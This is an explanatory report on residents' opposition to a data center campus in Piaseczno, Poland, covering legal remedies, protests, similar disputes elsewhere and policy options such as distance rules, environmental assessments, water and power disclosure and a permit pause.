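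Once the campus is running, the environmental inspectorate can fine an operator up to a million zlotys (about 230,000 euros) for breaching the conditions of the environmental decision. What those conditions contain matters more than the size of the fine. If the decision limits the hours of generator tests, neighbors can keep a log and report violations, but if it only says that the engines are for emergencies, a breach will be much harder to prove. The starosta can also set a binding noise limit for a site if official measurements show that it is too loud.

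Owners can also sue in civil court if noise or fumes exceed what is normal for the area. They don't need to have been parties to any earlier case, and a valid building permit doesn't automatically protect the operator. But they would have to wait for the nuisance to begin or show that it is likely, and they would probably need to pay for expert measurements.

It is unclear whether any resident, councilor or prosecutor has tried these remedies. The press has described only the petition, the protests and the calls for resignations, none of which suspends a deadline.

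## Whether Poland needs separate rules for data centers

Most deadlines for challenging the campus had passed by autumn 2026, and talks with the municipality had broken down. Potocka said in early November that the municipality had just refused to meet her group. By then the group had turned to national lawmakers, and on November 6 it protested outside the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament.

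### The protest outside parliament

Several dozen people came, according to WP Finanse's *Protest przeciwko centrom danych. Polakom się "ulało". Wielki roast AI* (2026). Potocka said her group wasn't against technology but wanted companies to build in a controlled way. She complained that Poland has no national rules for data centers, and that the Sejm's deregulation committee was discussing how to make building them even easier.

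Many others came to protest against AI itself. They chanted, "You use up megawatts, you take our jobs." A woman who introduced herself as a programmer said that employers use AI to get more work for less pay, because people who fear being replaced can't fight for a raise. A representative of an artists' collective complained about a large advertisement with an AI-generated glass bottle. Rules about where companies may build data centers wouldn't help with either complaint.

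Besides a halt to new projects, the protesters wanted rules that protect jobs, people and the environment, Super Express reported. They also asked the government to review building permits it had already issued. The review was the only demand that could directly affect the Sien Real campus, since a halt to new projects would leave its permits in force. But a review could overturn a permit only for a serious legal defect. One Piaseczno resident told WP Finanse that she would accept only a permanent end to construction, not a smaller campus.

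Protesters used a banner to ask Prime Minister Tusk for help. Residents of Piaseczno and Józefosław had already appealed to him, Rzeczpospolita reported on September 21. It is unclear whether Tusk, his ministers or the Sejm has replied.

### Disputes elsewhere in Poland

The longest-running dispute is in Reguły, where residents had been fighting Hillwood's 126-megawatt campus for four years. They worry mainly about drinking water and the power grid. Hillwood has provisionally agreed to move the buildings farther from houses, according to Rzeczpospolita. Such a change is much harder to get in Piaseczno, where excavators are already on site.

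The Warsaw association Miasto Jest Nasze ("The City Is Ours") objects to cooling commercial data centers with water from the Vistula. Money.pl reported on November 5 that the association says a contract for such cooling is already in force and wants an explanation from city hall. The contract is probably for Reguły, which would get its water from Warsaw's waterworks. The volume of water and the city's answer are unclear.

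Residents in the municipality of Piaseczno also oppose the second data center project, probably the one that Interia Biznes calls LF1. It is unclear what capacity it would have and whether the developer still wants to build the access road across residents' plots.

People in the southern city of Bielsko-Biała fear that a very large data center will take their water, electricity and jobs, while the investor calls it an opportunity for the region, according to WP Wiadomości's *AI nas wykończy, tylko inaczej niż myślimy. Porażająca cena rozwoju "bestii"* (2026). Residents protested there in the summer, as they did in Domiechowice, a village near Bełchatów in central Poland. Bełchatów has the country's largest coal-fired power station, so its strong grid connections may attract developers. The size and outcome of both projects are unclear.

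People also protested in Nowa Wieś, east of Warsaw, and in Kajetany, where people had objections even though no one commented during the official proceedings.

### How many data centers Warsaw has

Warsaw Business Journal counted 28 data centers in the Warsaw market, belonging to 17 companies, with 159 megawatts of capacity and another 156 planned. Oladimeji's higher count of 45, which also appears in a photo caption in Sawka's article, probably comes from online directories, which cover a wider area and count more loosely. The directory page *T-Mobile Warszawa-Piasecznie Data Center* lists 45 locations within 50 miles (80 kilometers) of T-Mobile's building. Data Center Map lists the Reguły campus once as a whole and again as four buildings, and it includes projects that companies have only announced. Baxtel, the directory Oladimeji writes for, lists planned buildings on one campus separately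 and includes a mobile phone switching center that also rents out server space.

The figure of 156 planned megawatts may be too low. Hillwood's project would account for 126 of them, leaving 30 for all other projects. Sien Real's campus could account for all 30 if its generator figure refers to fuel input, and would far exceed them if it refers to electrical output. The planned total therefore probably leaves out at least one large project. Stoen Operator's agreements for future grid connections in the Warsaw area also far exceed that total, at more than 500 megawatts, although developers sometimes reserve power for sites they never build.

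### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of special rules can point out that Polish law already covers most of what a data center does to its neighbors. Noise limits apply to fans on any roof, large generators go through environmental screening, and a waterworks can refuse a connection it can't supply. A law specific to data centers would also have to define them, and companies could try to avoid it by describing their projects differently, which wouldn't exempt them from an ordinary noise limit.

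This is a good argument about noise, but a weaker one about electricity. A mayor decides on one project at a time and can't judge how many of them together would affect the national power supply. At full load all year, the Sien Real campus would use 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the electricity Poland now consumes. The 500 megawatts in Stoen's agreements would use about 2.5 percent. Rzeczpospolita cites a report that electricity bills in Ireland rose by 1.4 billion euros, partly because of the country's more than 80 data centers. Those data centers use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity. Poland is far from that share, but only the national government could decide how close to it the country should get.

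Stricter rules could discourage investment in data centers. According to government figures, the sector added about 10.6 billion zlotys to the Polish economy in 2025 and supported some 41,000 jobs. AI companies told Rzeczpospolita unofficially that local opposition was growing, and the newspaper warned that this opposition could slow investment, as it has in countries that imposed moratoria. The Polish government also wants the EU to place one of its AI gigafactories in Poland. If companies built elsewhere, Poland would lose the investment and any digital sovereignty that came with it.

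However, Audytel identifies the availability of cheap electricity, not permits, as the main barrier to growth. The screenings at Kajetany and Tarczyn took seven and eight months, and a full assessment might have added several more. Sien Real's project should take five years from approval to completion. On a project that long, a few extra months would be annoying but would hardly drive away a company that had found a site with enough power. Clear rules could even save developers time if they prevented conflicts like the one in Reguły.

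### Minimum distances

A rule setting a minimum distance from houses would have been the surest way to change the outcome in Piaseczno, if it had been in force before the approval. If the site were square, it would be about 213 meters wide. The table assumes that the nearest houses are 35 meters from one side of the site and that the rule applies to all buildings and outdoor equipment.

| Required distance from houses (meters) | Share of the site still usable (percent) |
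|---|---|
| 100 | 69 |
| 150 | 46 |
| 200 | 22 |
| 250 | 0 |

If data centers had to be at least 100 meters from houses, Sien Real could probably have built a smaller or taller campus. With a 250-meter minimum, it would have needed another site. Houses on other sides of the original site would reduce the usable area further.

It is hard to set one distance for all data centers, because it would be far too strict for some designs or far too lenient for others. Residents told Rzeczpospolita that the campus could have up to 112 dry coolers (large radiators with fans), each with a sound power level of up to 92 or 93 decibels. Together they would produce about 113 decibels. Over open ground, with no screens and the fans at full speed, the noise would fall to the night limit of 40 decibels only after about 1.8 kilometers. With screens that remove 12 decibels and slower fans that remove another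 8, it would reach that limit after about 180 meters.

Poland has tried a strict distance rule for wind turbines. A 2016 law required them to stand at least ten times their height from homes, often more than 1.5 kilometers, and nearly stopped new wind farm projects on land. Parliament reduced the distance to 700 meters in 2023. A more flexible rule for data centers could set a minimum distance of perhaps 100 meters and let developers build closer only if independent measurements at a similar site showed that the noise would be well below the limit.

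The definition of a data center would matter as much as the distance. The Netherlands restricts very large data centers to a few places, but the rule covers only sites of more than 10 hectares with a grid connection of at least 70 megawatts. A Polish rule with the same thresholds would not cover the Piaseczno campus, however much power it used, because the site is only about 4.5 hectares.

### Mandatory assessments and better notices

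Officials decided that the state's data centers at Leszno (gov.pl) and Kręczki Kaputy (gov.pl), like the projects at Kajetany and Tarczyn, didn't need a full environmental assessment. The decisions may have been reasonable, but they show why residents don't want officials to choose which projects need one.

Poland's existing rules treat a data center's backup generators like engines that run constantly. Two members of the Sejm asked the climate ministry how to classify these generators, and deputy minister Mikołaj Dorożała (2026) replied on July 28 that both kinds of engine count toward the thresholds for screening and for a mandatory assessment. Officials in Piaseczno therefore couldn't ignore the generators on the grounds that they would rarely run, and the engines alone may have been enough to make a full assessment mandatory.

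A rule based on the IT load would be easier to apply. Requiring a full assessment for every data center above 20 megawatts would have covered the campus under either interpretation of its generator figure, while a 50-megawatt threshold would have covered it only under the higher one. Audytel says new data centers in Poland average slightly more than 8 megawatts, so both thresholds would exempt most ordinary projects.

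Even a full assessment might not have changed the outcome, because the municipality could have announced the public comment period in the same bulletin and under the same name, which few people recognized. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Resist Data Centers* gives European communities practical steps to take when a company plans a data center nearby, but such advice helps only people who hear about the plan in time.

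The law could also require a letter to every address within a set distance, such as 300 meters, stating in plain words that a company wants to build a data center. This would cost very little. Renata, who lives about 300 meters from the campus and never got the contractor's leaflet, might have learned of the project in 2024 from such a letter. She and her neighbors could have asked for quieter equipment or a different layout before the developer had its approval, though the letter wouldn't have given them the right to stop the project.

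### Disclosing water and power

EU law already requires data centers to report their energy and water use. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers sites whose servers can draw at least 500 kilowatts, so it will apply to the Piaseczno campus whichever estimate of its power capacity is right. Operators have to send the previous year's figures to a European database by May 15 each year. The figures include installed IT load, electricity use, total water use, drinking water use, reused waste heat and energy from renewable sources. Data centers used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

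This reporting will be of limited use to residents. The directive also requires operators to publish basic information about each site, including who owns and runs it, but they can withhold trade secrets. The European Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU but keeps the detailed figures for individual data centers confidential. The reports cover water use over a whole year, so they won't show demand on a hot evening. If the halls open in 2029, the first report will be due in May 2030, too late to influence the approval.

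Poland could require developers to publish the most important figures when they apply for the environmental decision. These should include peak daily and hourly water demand, the grid power they want, and the number of generators and their yearly test hours. Developers may object that they don't yet know their tenant or that competitors could learn their plans. But they could publish maximum values, as they already do for peak water demand when they ask for a connection.

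The public already knows some of these figures for Piaseczno, such as the number of generators and the daily water demand. Since the protests began, Sien Real has started an information campaign with forecasts of water use, electricity use and noise, according to WP Finanse, though residents say the data contain many inaccuracies. Publishing such forecasts in 2024 would probably have cost the company little. The campus might still have been built on the same site, but residents could have challenged the numbers while officials were still deciding.

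### A pause on permits

A pause would give the government time to write rules before companies secured more sites. Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centers in July 2019 and allowed them again about a year later, with limits on their location and power use. A pause therefore doesn't have to become permanent, but it needs an end date so investors can plan around it. It would also have to take effect quickly, or developers would rush to apply before it began.

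A pause on new permits would probably come too late to affect Sien Real. It could delay the campus only if the company still lacked permits for some of the four buildings or needed to amend the ones it had. It might have a greater effect on the second project in the municipality, depending on which approvals its developer already has. Stopping construction that already has a valid permit would require a special law, and the state might have to compensate the company.

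### What the government and the EU are preparing

Some of the work under way would make data centers easier to build. At an industry conference on April 15, the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced a review of Polish and European administrative procedures for new data centers, Link Leaders (2026) reported. Potocka described the discussion in the Sejm's deregulation committee in similar terms. It is unclear whether the review or the discussion has produced a bill.

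The 2023 special act for the state's own data centers shows that parliament can write separate rules for data centers. The *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii*, a Sejm committee report, dealt with the government bill that became the act. However, the act helps the state build its own data centers and does nothing for people who live near private ones.

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in early June 2026. In *Komisja Europejska wymienia Polskę wśród kluczowych nowych lokalizacji centrów danych*, the Polish Data Center Association sees the act as a chance to speed up the sector's growth in Poland. If the EU adopted it, Polish permit rules would have to be compatible with it.

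The climate ministry's work is more promising for residents who want stricter assessments. Dorożała wrote in July that the ministry had never received questions about how to classify data centers and had seen no sign that the rules needed revising. It had no plans for special rules on backup generators. But it was preparing a bill, known as UD224, to amend the environmental assessment act, and was analyzing possible changes to the list of projects that need an assessment. Those changes could also loosen the requirements, for example by exempting emergency generators. After the analysis, the ministry intends to publish a draft of the new list, and anyone will be able to comment on it.
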